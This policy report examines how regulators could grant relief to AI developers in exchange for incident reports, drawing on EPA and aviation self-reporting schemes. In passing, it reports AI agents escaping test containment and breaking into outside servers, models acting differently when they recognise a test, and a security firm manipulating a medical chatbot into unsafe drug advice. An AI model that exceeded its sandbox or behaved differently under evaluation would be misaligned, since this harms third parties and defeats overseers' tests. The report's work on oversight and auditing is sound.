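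In September 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued its first no-action letter, to Upstart. The letter, which was to last three years, said the Bureau's staff had no present intention of recommending action against the company under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act over its lending model. In return, Upstart agreed to tell the Bureau about the applications it received, how it decided which to approve, how it reduced risks to consumers, and whether its model widened access to credit for people lenders had traditionally neglected.

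The Bureau reported in August 2019 that Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, and that the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower. Both are relative changes, so if the traditional model approved 1,000 people at an average of 20%, Upstart's would approve 1,270 at an average of 16.8%. Applicants with middling credit scores, between 620 and 660, were about twice as likely to get a loan. The gains appeared in every racial, ethnic and sex group the company tested, with approvals up by 23% to 29%.

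Upstart calculated these figures itself, and the Bureau attributed them to the company. The baseline was a hypothetical model that used ordinary application and credit data without machine learning. This is a sensible way to test whether the new approach adds anything, but it doesn't show how Upstart compared with its competitors, some of whom may have used better models than the baseline. The comparison also changed the data and the method together, so a regulator couldn't tell from the headline figures whether the education data, which carried much of the legal risk, contributed to the results.

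A model could also still discriminate even if approvals rose by a similar percentage for every group. Suppose the traditional model approved 40% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants. If approvals rose by 27% in both groups, the rates would be 50.8% and 25.4%. More Black applicants would be approved than before, but they would still be half as likely as white applicants to get a loan, and the gap would have grown from 20 percentage points to 25.4. Upstart did run separate fair-lending tests, and according to the Bureau these showed no disparities that required further analysis under the company's compliance plan.

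In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, requested loan quotes from Upstart for invented applicants who differed only in their college. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid about $3,500 more over five years on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. A handful of invented applicants can't establish how the model treated borrowers in general, and Upstart disputed the conclusions. But later that year it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, examine its lending. The firm found substantial differences between the approval rates of Black and white applicants, but the firm and Upstart never agreed on whether a less discriminatory model would have been accurate enough to use.

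The Bureau had meanwhile given Upstart a new three-year letter in November 2020. In the spring of 2022, Upstart told the Bureau that it wanted to add a significant number of new variables to its model, which the Bureau needed time to review. Rather than wait, Upstart asked the Bureau to terminate the letter, and the Bureau did so in June 2022 without finding that the company had broken the law. That September the Bureau, under a new director, scrapped its no-action policy, saying that the policy had failed to promote innovation that benefited consumers.

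Upstart could leave its arrangement with the Bureau and lose only some reassurance, because a lender doesn't need the Bureau's permission before using a new model. A company in the FDA's pilot is in a weaker position, since if it left, it would have to withdraw its device from ACCESS patients until it had authorisation. It may also face the same problem with updates. Limbic's system runs on a general-purpose language model from another company, and the makers of such models regularly retire old versions. The *Nature Medicine* study found that four different models performed similarly inside Limbic's system, which is some reason to allow a replacement without a full review. A regulator offering relief to an AI developer should agree beforehand which changes need approval and how quickly it will respond.

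### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it power to negotiate "regulatory mitigation" with individual companies. An agreement can lower fines, give the company time to correct a violation before any penalty, or relax other state requirements. Under the 2024 law, an agreement could last 12 months and be extended once, by up to 12 more.

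The best-known agreement is with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Utah announced it in January 2026. A licensed professional ordinarily has to approve a renewal, but the agreement eventually lets the software do so alone. A patient pays about $4 and answers questions about their health, and the system either renews the prescription or refers the patient to a doctor. It covers about 190 common medicines and excludes riskier ones, including opioid painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections.

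Doctors review less of the software's work in stages. They check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software issues them. After that, they review renewals after they are issued, and later only a sample. The company reports the software's performance and any safety problems to the state, so officials can stop the process before the next stage.

If doctors found no errors in 250 checks, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. That would mean up to about 120 mistakes in 10,000 unsupervised renewals. Many might be harmless, such as renewing a drug a month longer than a doctor would have. But a rare and dangerous interaction between two drugs could easily fail to appear in the first 250 cases, so the later reviews are more important than they may look. Setting the number of checks separately for each drug class is a good idea, because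 a system that handles cholesterol drugs well may do worse with blood thinners.

Doctronic's supporters most often quote a figure from before the agreement. In a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, the company's researchers found that the system's treatment plan was consistent with the human doctor's in 99.2% of cases. Its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. The consultations were for new complaints rather than renewals, and agreement with one doctor doesn't prove that either was right. The state's record of what happened to patients after their renewals will be a much better guide.

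In early 2026 an outside security firm, Mindgard, reported that it had manipulated Doctronic's chatbot into giving unsafe advice about drugs. The Utah service limits what an attacker could gain because it excludes opioids and requires an existing prescription. Still, doctors who review ordinary renewals would be unlikely to discover such a flaw, because ordinary patients aren't trying to trick the system. The state would also need to ask for the results of adversarial testing.

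Utah can relax only its own rules. The FDA could still require authorisation if the software counts as a medical device, and an injured patient may still have a claim. Doctronic has taken out malpractice insurance that covers the AI system, so the insurer also has a reason to monitor the error rate.

### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let companies that develop or use AI apply to have federal regulations waived or modified for two years. They could renew a waiver up to four times, for a total of ten years. An applicant would have to identify the rule that stood in its way, describe the benefits of its product, and explain how it would limit risks to health, safety and consumers' finances.

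Applications would go through the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to the agency responsible for each rule, which would have 90 days to decide. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the White House office, whose director could overrule the agency. A company with a waiver would have to report within 72 hours any incident that harmed health or safety, caused economic damage or involved an unfair or deceptive practice. The White House office would report to Congress each year on the waivers and on which rules Congress might amend or repeal.

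A short deadline would have helped the Australian officials who waited weeks to hear from OpenAI, but when it starts matters a great deal. Anthropic found its models' April intrusions only in July, so a deadline that ran from the incident would have passed before anyone at the company knew there was something to report. The duty also applies mainly to incidents that cause harm, so it leaves out most near misses.

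Cruz argues that rules written before modern AI can needlessly block useful products, and that temporary waivers would reveal which ones do. That is plausible for some rules. For example, requiring a human to sign a form may protect nobody once software has checked the contents. Public Citizen objected that the bill would make safety rules optional and treat the public as test subjects. Its concern is strongest where the people at risk never chose the product, such as those living near a factory with an experimental control system. Medicare patients in the FDA's pilot, by contrast, have to give consent.

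The White House science office's proposed power to overrule agencies is harder to defend. The FDA employs people who evaluate medical devices, so it can judge whether a therapy app is too risky for its pilot. The science office has a small staff and would rule on medicine, finance and transport. It also answers directly to the president, so companies might reasonably expect political connections to count. Cruz could remove much of this objection by letting the office question a refusal and demand reasons, while leaving the final decision to the agency.

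The bill would do little for the developer in the hacking example, because it covers only regulations, and the FTC's power to pursue unfair practices comes from a statute. A hospital or bank that wanted to use a frontier model would have far more to gain, and regulators might learn more about how such models fail in practice from its reports than from the developer's own tests.

Congress has not enacted the SANDBOX Act. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Cruz would then have to reintroduce it in a Senate where Democrats control the committees.

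## How conditions are set and checked

The FDA and Utah negotiated conditions with each company before relaxing any rules. A regulator that wants reports of accidents can't negotiate this way, because nobody knows in advance which developer will have one. It has to publish its conditions, then check whether each developer that asks for relief has met them. Environmental and aviation regulators have done this for decades, so an AI regulator would have precedents to work from.

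### EPA's nine conditions

Under EPA's Audit Policy, set out in *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), a company that meets all nine conditions pays no punitive penalty, and one that misses only the first has that penalty cut by 75%. In both cases EPA generally won't recommend prosecuting the company, though employees can still face charges for their own crimes.

| Condition | What the company must do | What EPA is guarding against |
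|---|---|---|
| Systematic discovery | Find the violation through an audit or compliance system | Companies that rely on luck to find problems |
| Voluntary discovery | Find it through checks that no law, permit or order required | Rewards for compulsory monitoring |
| Prompt disclosure | Tell EPA in writing within 21 days | Harm that grows while the company waits |
| Independence | Report before a regulator or outsider would probably have exposed it | Confessions from companies about to be caught |
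| Correction | Repair the violation and any harm, usually within 60 days of discovery | Confession without repair |
| Prevention | Agree to steps that will stop a recurrence | Repairs that leave the cause in place |
| No repetition | Have no similar violation at the same site in three years, and no pattern across sites in five | Companies that keep breaking the rules and confessing |
| No excluded violation | Have caused no serious harm or imminent danger, and broken no earlier order or settlement | Leniency in the gravest cases |
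| Cooperation | Give EPA the information it needs, and hide or destroy nothing | Partial confessions |

The 21 days start when any employee has reasonable grounds to believe that a violation may have occurred, so a manager can't gain time by leaving an engineer's message unread. EPA originally allowed only ten days. According to FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin*, 53 of the first 274 disclosures missed that deadline, and about half of those met every other condition, so lateness alone disqualified them.

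By 2000, EPA had never refused relief on the grounds that a violation had caused serious harm or imminent danger. It may have interpreted that exclusion narrowly, or companies with such violations may not have come forward.

The policy remains in force, but its value to companies also depends on how strictly EPA enforces the law. Fish and Walkley (2026), in *Client Notice EPA Memorandum*, explain that in December 2025 the head of EPA's enforcement office told staff to put compliance ahead of long negotiations and aggressive enforcement. ArentFox Schiff's law firm note *How EPA’s Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses* presents this instruction as a further reason to disclose. The theory of self-reporting implies that it weakens the incentive to disclose, because a company that expects a mild penalty if caught has less to gain from a discount.

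### Two aviation schemes

Pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and anyone else who sees a hazard can report it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started the programme in 1975 but had NASA receive the reports because it thought anonymity would bring in more information. *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (FAA, 2021) explains that each form has a strip with the reporter's name on it. NASA date-stamps the strip and returns it without keeping a copy, then removes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved.

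The FAA can't use the report, or anything derived from it, to punish anybody. If it learns of the violation from another source, it can still investigate and record a finding, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unfit to fly.
- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
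- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

In its summary, NASA counts the ten days from the event, which would be harsher on someone who learned of a mistake late. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to investigators with the names attached.

The Aviation Safety Action Program works inside individual airlines and repair companies. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), a committee considers each employee's report. The committee has one member from management, one from the FAA and usually one from the employees' union. The members look for a decision they can all accept, even if it is no one's first choice. If they can't agree on a report about an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides whether to accept it. The FAA takes no action against an employee whose report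 the committee accepts, provided the employee completes any training the committee asks for.

The committee excludes reckless and intentional violations, apart from some emergency decisions by pilots. It also excludes reports involving crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification, and it may exclude a repeated mistake if it has already tried to correct the cause. The FAA can use all of a falsified report as evidence. If a report is excluded for recklessness, the FAA can use basic facts such as the date and flight number to open an investigation, but it generally has to find its own evidence.

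The deadline has loosened. AIN (2017), an aviation news outlet, reported that the FAA was planning to relax a push for reports within 24 hours. Since 2020 the committee has decided for itself how much lateness matters, and it ignores lateness when the report is the FAA's only evidence of the event.

Both schemes mainly protect individuals. An airline reports its own violations through a separate programme, and the FAA can accept the airline's disclosure even if it has already learned of the violation from an employee's report. An AI regulator should copy that rule. Otherwise a developer could lose its relief because an engineer reported an intrusion early, and managers would have a reason to discourage engineers from reporting.

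### Conditions for an AI developer

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues write that the designers of a reporting system must choose which events count, what a report contains, who files it and when, who sees it, and what penalties and protections apply. The hacking example shows which of the older answers would work for AI.

EPA's policy covers violations of law. The developer whose agent entered a stranger's server may not know whether it has broken any law, so relief should depend on what happened, not on whether it was a violation, and reporting the event shouldn't count as admitting one. The federal definition of a control incident could be used to decide which events qualify. Its category for near misses would include cases where the developer found the open connection before the agent used it.

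EPA generally gives no relief to a site that is already under investigation or has received a broad request for information. If an AI regulator copied this rule word for word, it could shut out Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which the FTC has subpoenaed. The regulator could instead exclude only the incidents that investigators already know about.

The other condition is voluntary discovery. If Congress required developers to review their test logs, any intrusions they found that way would no longer qualify. A developer could then lose relief for the discoveries the law was meant to produce.

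A 21-day reporting deadline is too long when an agent has copied working credentials. A better rule would require a short notice within 72 hours, the period in the SANDBOX Act, and a full report within 21 days. If the engineer reads the logs on a Monday morning, the regulator and the injured company would know by Thursday which server the agent entered. The developer would have until the end of the third week to explain why the network was connected.

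The reporting period could also start when the developer should have known about the intrusion, as it does for pilots, so that a company couldn't gain time by leaving its logs unread. But a company that finds old intrusions, as Anthropic did, might already be too late to report them, and one that expected this would have less reason to search. EPA's approach seems better, because a company that finds its violation through regular checks gets a larger penalty reduction than one that finds it by chance. A late report should still earn a reduction, though a smaller one, because the regulator may have no other way of learning about the intrusion.

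The first notice needs to give only the time of the intrusion, the systems the agent entered, what it took and whether it still has access. The full report should give the model version, the agent's instructions and tools, the network settings, the safeguards in use and a complete record of what the agent did. It should also say which other test runs the developer has searched. For example, the regulator needs to know if the same faulty connection was used in 500 runs and the developer has read the logs of only one.

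**Repair and notice.** The 60 days EPA allows for repairs might be reasonable for rebuilding a test system, but a developer can close the connection at once. The developer should also tell the injured company which credentials to replace and pay for the clean-up. Telling the company makes a lawsuit more likely, so this condition makes reporting more expensive unless a use restriction comes with it. A developer that can't reach the company, as happened to Anthropic in one of its three cases, should be able to satisfy the condition by showing how it tried and asking the regulator to help.

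**Preservation of logs.** EPA forbids companies to destroy evidence after they discover a possible violation. That rule would come too late for a developer that automatically deletes test logs after 30 days. If it discovered in July that an intrusion had happened in April, the logs would already be gone. Developers that want relief should have to keep such logs for a set period, perhaps a year, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The developer could also send the regulator a digital fingerprint of the logs with its first notice. This is a short code computed from the logs that would no longer match if anybody later altered them, though it would not reveal earlier changes.

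The injured company will probably want the developer to delete its copies of the company's records, but investigators may need them as evidence. An outside custodian could hold one sealed copy until the case closes.

**Exclusions.** The FAA defines recklessness as gross disregard for safety or deliberate indifference to it. A developer that misunderstood its testing firm about the connection was careless, but probably not reckless. If an engineer had warned that the network was open and a manager had run the test anyway, the developer should lose its relief. Many cases will fall between these two, and a developer's lawyers may advise against reporting if they can't predict whether its conduct will count as reckless. The aviation rule would also help here, since a report excluded for recklessness could prompt an investigation but couldn't itself serve as evidence.

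Concealment is easier to judge. A developer that deletes logs after discovering the intrusion, or leaves a second victim out of its report, should lose all protection, and the regulator should be free to use everything the developer submitted.

Repetition is harder to define, because a frontier developer has no obvious equivalent of EPA's "site". If a second intrusion anywhere in the company counted as a repeat, a developer running hundreds of thousands of tests could soon be disqualified. If only intrusions by the same model counted, every new release would restart the count. The aviation committees look at the cause, which makes more sense. Three intrusions through one faulty connection, all found in the same review, would count as one failure, but a fourth through the same fault a year later would be a repeat.

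Refusing relief to repeat offenders can also discourage them from reporting. In the earlier example with a use restriction, a developer facing the full penalty lost $2 million by reporting and $1.8 million by staying silent, so a developer that had lost its discount would hide the second intrusion. To make it report, the regulator would have to raise the penalty for a concealed repeat intrusion from $1 million to about $1.7 million.

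Grave harm presents a similar problem. If an agent shut down a hospital's computers, few people would want the developer to escape a penalty, but the hospital would urgently need to know what the agent had done. The regulator could refuse to waive the penalty but reduce it for a developer that reported the shutdown within hours. The developer would have less hope of hiding the shutdown because the hospital would notice it, although the hospital might not know whose agent was responsible.

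### Making test results comparable

Suppose two developers send the regulator results from the same hacking exercise. One reports that its model succeeded 10% of the time, the other 65%. The models could still be equally capable, because the first developer may have reported the success rate for single attempts, while the second gave its model ten attempts and counted a success if any of them worked. A model that succeeds in 10% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time.

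*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or reveals whether a company softened or withheld bad results. A regulator that offers relief for evaluation data therefore has to specify how developers should produce and describe the data.

The first thing to establish is the exact model version, because developers keep training and adjusting their models. A result from March may be a poor guide to the version customers get in May.

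The regulator also needs to know how hard the developer tried to draw out the model's abilities. A model with a web browser, specialist hacking tools and a week of computing time may succeed where the same model with a simple prompt fails. Even a single setting can affect test results. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Claude models sometimes resisted jailbreaks better with their reasoning switched off, and that OpenAI's models made more false statements when they couldn't browse the web. OpenAI said the exercise wasn't meant to rank the models.

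Developers should report every run, including those they abandoned. A company that tries twenty configurations and submits only the most reassuring one can mislead the regulator even if every number it reports is accurate. The regulator can prevent this by agreeing the test plan with the developer beforehand, as the FDA does in its TEMPO pilot, and asking how many runs the developer started, finished and discarded.

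Developers need to report test results with safeguards on and with safeguards off, because a regulator that received only one set could badly misjudge the risk. Suppose a model completes 2 of 100 hacking tasks with its safeguards on and 60 with them off. The first figure shows how well the safeguards held in that test, while the second is a better guide to what someone could do after stealing the model or finding a way around them.

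Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, and full documentation doesn't solve this problem. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found this behaviour in work with OpenAI, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Developers could report separately on the runs in which the model's written reasoning mentioned a test. For example, if an agent attacked outside systems in 2% of the 600 runs that mentioned a test and 8% of the 400 that didn't, the overall rate of 4.4% would hide a fourfold difference. Separate reporting is only a partial remedy, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down, so a regulator should also compare test results with logs from ordinary use wherever it can.

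### Checking the developer's account

EPA relies heavily on self-certification. Within 60 days of disclosing a violation online, a company has to certify that it has corrected the violation and met the policy's conditions. For some routine violations of chemical reporting rules, EPA's system then automatically confirms that there will be no penalty, provided the disclosure was accurate and complete. The agency spot-checks these cases. Other companies receive only an acknowledgement. If EPA later considers taking action against them, it decides then whether they qualify.

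Few AI intrusions would be routine enough for automatic approval. But an acknowledgement alone would do little to reassure a frontier developer facing several possible lawsuits, so an AI regulator should promise a decision by a fixed date.

The signature matters because knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime, generally punishable by up to five years in prison, even in a voluntary report. However, prosecutors have to prove that the person knew the statement was false, and an executive who never asked the engineers may not have known. The certificate should therefore name the people who searched the logs and describe what they searched for.

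Auditors can then check the logs themselves, but a random sample would probably miss a rare intrusion. Anthropic found its six bad runs among 141,006. An auditor who picked 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six, and would have needed about 15,400 runs for a 50% chance. Auditors could work much more efficiently by searching every log for signs of trouble, such as a connection to an address outside the test network, and then having people read the suspicious ones.

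That works only if the auditor receives all the logs. Brundage and colleagues consider completeness one of the main unsolved problems in AI auditing. They suggest rewarding whistleblowers and accounting for a company's computing power, which could expose tests missing from its records. They propose four levels of assurance for audits. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to do that. A regulator that bases relief on an independent audit should say which level it expects, because the audit could otherwise provide very little assurance.

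If an auditor finds that the developer lied, the regulator needs to be able to withdraw the relief. The aviation committees can reopen a closed report when new evidence shows that they should have excluded it. An AI regulator should limit this power to falsehoods and omissions that would have changed its decision, and let the developer respond first. An honest developer could easily get the number of copied records slightly wrong in a report it wrote within three days. Stolt-Nielsen spent years fighting for its leniency agreement, which shows why companies would care about such limits.

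### Protecting the people who check

Outside testers face legal risks of their own. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour for auditors and researchers who test AI systems in good faith. A developer might sue an auditor if a critical report caused the developer's share price to fall. Audit firms usually have much less money than developers, so they might refuse to audit the riskiest systems, where an independent check would be most useful. Independent researchers also worry that a developer will suspend their accounts, because rules meant to stop criminals from misusing a model can also apply to safety tests.

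The proposal would protect testers from lawsuits and account suspensions if they followed disclosed rules for the test, reported their findings responsibly, avoided taking or misusing sensitive information, and did nothing otherwise illegal. In a dispute, testers would have to show that they had met these conditions. Developers could offer much of this protection by contract now, if they published what testers may do, set up a reporting channel, and promised not to retaliate.

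The proposal also requires that the safe harbour leave no gap in which neither the auditor nor the developer is liable. In the hacking example, such a gap could arise if an outside testing firm had left the connection open. If a safe harbour shielded the firm, and the developer persuaded a court that the fault was entirely the firm's, the injured company would have nobody to sue. A narrower law could protect the firm from the developer's claims over its findings, but not from a third party's claim over a break-in.

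Several contributors work for organisations that would benefit from this protection, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Their case is still persuasive, because a regulator can't rely on outside checks if the people who do them are afraid to publish.

The safe harbour would not protect developers. Brundage and colleagues mention liability shields for developers only briefly and warn against giving companies "something for nothing", such as broad protection in return for a shallow audit. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that even the best precautions couldn't plausibly have stopped. The developer in the hacking example could have prevented the intrusion by checking its own network, so it doesn't fit that description.

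### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company may see an intrusion before its managers decide whether to report it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, tried a limited version of this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Readers can't see the text the companies redacted, but METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of it was important to the report's conclusions.

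Anthropic announced terms for a closer arrangement with METR in October, and OpenAI announced terms for closer arrangements with its assessors in November. The table compares the two companies' terms. OpenAI's most detailed terms are for Apollo.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six METR employees | Apollo (six people for four months), METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
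| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have | What each agreed assessment needs, such as code, training data and unreleased models |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, model architecture | For Apollo, only agreed claims, models and periods |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, but can ask for more |
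| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence |
| Disputes | METR can publicly question redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Anthropic's terms are better suited to finding unreported incidents. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, METR can publish its analysis of incidents as well as of general risks. If METR's staff found the log of the agent's visit to the server, Anthropic couldn't stop them from publishing their conclusions.

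At OpenAI, the same log might fall outside every firm's assignment, because none of the assignments is a general search for incidents. Apollo is examining whether models covertly work against their developers, but the agent in the example was following instructions to hack and reached the wrong target. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce on its alignment tests and Goodfire on what happens inside models during training.

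Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned the intrusion over lunch, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence before publishing that. Apollo could still tell readers if OpenAI had refused to confirm something.

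In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, argued that the November terms fell well short, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx noted that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages, where employees might discuss problems before anybody wrote a formal report. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such assessments and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors. Zvi thinks the terms break Altman's promise but that OpenAI deserves some credit for voluntarily choosing credible assessors.

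Anthropic's arrangement has its own weaknesses. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR, and that those in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. Both companies also choose their own evaluators. After an incident, a developer's lawyers may take charge of the investigation, and the exclusion of legally privileged material might then prevent METR from reading the best account of what went wrong. A regulator could still give credit for embedded evaluators if they could see the original logs and had the developer's agreement to report incidents directly to the regulator.

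### Who should receive the reports

The EPA receives disclosures itself and publishes the agreements it reaches, so that local people can see what a company did. It also opposes laws that keep companies' audits secret. In aviation, NASA receives reports that the FAA never sees in identifiable form. Wei and Heim suggest that learning from failures and holding companies responsible may need separate systems.

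NASA can protect a pilot's identity by removing names from reports because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. Removing names would do little to protect frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them and the details of an intrusion could easily identify the company. An AI scheme would therefore need a legal ban on passing reports to enforcers.

It could still copy NASA's dated receipt. The developer would report the intrusion to a separate body and keep the receipt. If the FTC later heard about the intrusion from the injured company, the developer could produce the receipt, release its report and ask for the reduced penalty. The FTC would then check whether the developer had met the conditions. Until then, the separate body could study the report and warn other developers without involving the FTC.

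The obvious candidate is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. It isn't an enforcement agency, and OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since the Biden administration. But it has become less independent during 2026. In June, White House officials told it to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

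AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* adds that CAISSI's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two unnamed former officials. It also says the centre has no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Some people told AP that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Critics feared officials would alter or suppress its findings to suit the industry.

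A developer considering a confidential report would have a different worry, that it couldn't tell who would read it. The FTC's chair, for example, helps lead the White House task force. Anthropic might be particularly cautious, because some officials believed the White House had forced out the centre's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, in April over its feud with the company.

Congress could address this by giving CAISSI's director a fixed term and making it illegal for staff to pass identifiable reports to enforcers or the White House, except in cases such as crimes or urgent danger. It should also require the centre to publish what it learns. NASA regularly sends its findings to pilots and airlines, who can see what their reports achieved. A developer that reported a faulty test network to CAISSI today would have little assurance that other developers would hear about it.

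## Coverage, duration and representativeness of the data

Suppose developers trust the body that receives their reports and send it 40 in its first year. Officials would want to know how many incidents went unreported, and whether those were worse than the ones on file. Coverage is the share of all incidents that were reported, and representativeness is how closely the reported incidents resemble the full set. A regulator can have fairly good coverage and still be badly misled, for example if most of the missing incidents are serious ones.

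### Three measures of coverage

Coverage of developers is the easiest to measure. If four of ten frontier developers share data, coverage is 40%. Those four might account for most AI use worldwide or very little of it, so a regulator would do better to weight each developer by its number of users or its computing power.

Coverage of systems is the share of a developer's models that the data include. Unreleased models make it harder to measure. According to OpenAI, the model that drove the Hugging Face break-in was an internal model it never meant to release. If a developer has five public models and 15 internal ones, and shares test results only for the public models, its coverage of systems is 25%. The developer knows how many models it has, and an auditor could check that number against the company's computing records.

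Coverage of incidents matters most, but nobody knows the total number of incidents, because some go unnoticed. If developers notice half of their incidents and report 80% of those, coverage is 40%. Relief mainly affects whether developers report the incidents they notice. Even if they reported all of those, coverage would rise only to 50% unless they also searched their logs more thoroughly.

### Estimating what nobody reported

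A regulator could estimate the total number of incidents, including those nobody reported, by comparing two lists and checking how many incidents appear on both. One list would come from developers and the other from outsiders, such as security researchers and the companies whose systems the agents entered. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

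Suppose developers report 40 incidents, outsiders find 25, and 10 are on both lists. Developers therefore reported 10 of the outsiders' 25, or 40%. If they were just as likely to report every other incident, their 40 reports are 40% of the total:

total ≈ (40 × 25) / 10 = 100.

The two lists together contain 55 different incidents out of an estimated total of about 100, so about 45 are on neither. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If 12 incidents were on both lists, the estimated total would be 83, and if eight were, it would be 125.

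The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on the other, but this assumption can easily fail.

Outsiders may copy incidents from developers' announcements. If they add 15 incidents this way, their list grows to 40, the overlap grows to 25, and the estimated total falls to 64. Coverage then appears to rise from 40% to about 63%, although developers have reported nothing new.

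Public lists of AI incidents from 2026 rely on information from the developers themselves. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents that an AI agent found by searching public documents. All 24 came from the developers' own publications, 21 from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. Anthropic may simply have published more detail, so the counts don't show that its models are seven times as prone to misbehave as OpenAI's. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) is an entry in an international incident database, but an AI system wrote it from an article about incidents that OpenAI had discovered itself.

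Some incidents may also go unnoticed by both developers and outsiders. Suppose that the 100 incidents in the example all left traces on public websites, and that another 100 happened entirely inside private networks, where nobody noticed them. The lists and the estimate of 100 would be the same, but the true total would be 200 and coverage only 20%.

Relief itself can cause an error in the other direction. A developer has less reason to report an incident that outsiders have already found if it gets no relief for doing so. Suppose developers leave out five of the ten incidents that were on both lists. They then report 35 incidents, the overlap falls to five, and the estimated total rises to 175, although the true total is still 100.

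A regulator could reduce these errors by recording how each outsider learned of an incident and leaving out anything that came from the developer. It should also accept reports of incidents that are already known, even if they earn no relief. It also needs to recognise when two reports describe the same event, which is difficult if it removes all identifying details, as NASA does for pilots. It could give each report a number for the developer to pass on to the injured company, and use that number to match the two reports if the company later filed its own.

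### Why serious incidents go missing

Suppose that 100 incidents happen in a year, 90 minor and 10 serious. Developers report 60% of the minor ones, which are unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, but only 10% of the serious ones. The regulator therefore receives 54 minor reports and one serious report, which together cover 55% of incidents. Serious incidents make up less than 2% of these reports, although they were 10% of all incidents.

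The regulator doesn't know the reporting rates, so it can't correct for them by dividing 54 by 0.6 and one by 0.1. A single report is also a weak basis for any estimate. If each of the ten serious incidents has a 10% chance of being reported, there is a 35% chance that the regulator hears of none.

The distortion also changes with the relief offered. If more generous relief raised the reporting rate for serious incidents from 10% to 40%, the regulator would receive about four times as many such reports. Newspapers could then report a fourfold increase in serious AI incidents in a year when the models had behaved no differently. A regulator also shouldn't rank developers by how many incidents they report, because the most honest company could easily rank last.

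A list based on press coverage may instead contain too many dramatic incidents and too few near misses, because an incident such as an agent shutting down a hospital is hard to hide. This is another reason to collect reports from more than one kind of source.

### What the aviation data can be used for

The Aviation Safety Reporting System protects pilots and others who report their mistakes. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the system received 106,087 reports in 2023 and had received 2,068,784 since it began. Yet the FAA warns that the data "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends".

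Some groups in aviation are much keener than others to report events to NASA, and people may not report an event that seemed minor. NASA doesn't investigate most reports, and even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from what the flight recorder measured. NASA's analysts then choose which reports to code in full for the public database, so researchers who use it see only part of an already selective set. They can't check the originals, because NASA destroys them to protect the people who reported.

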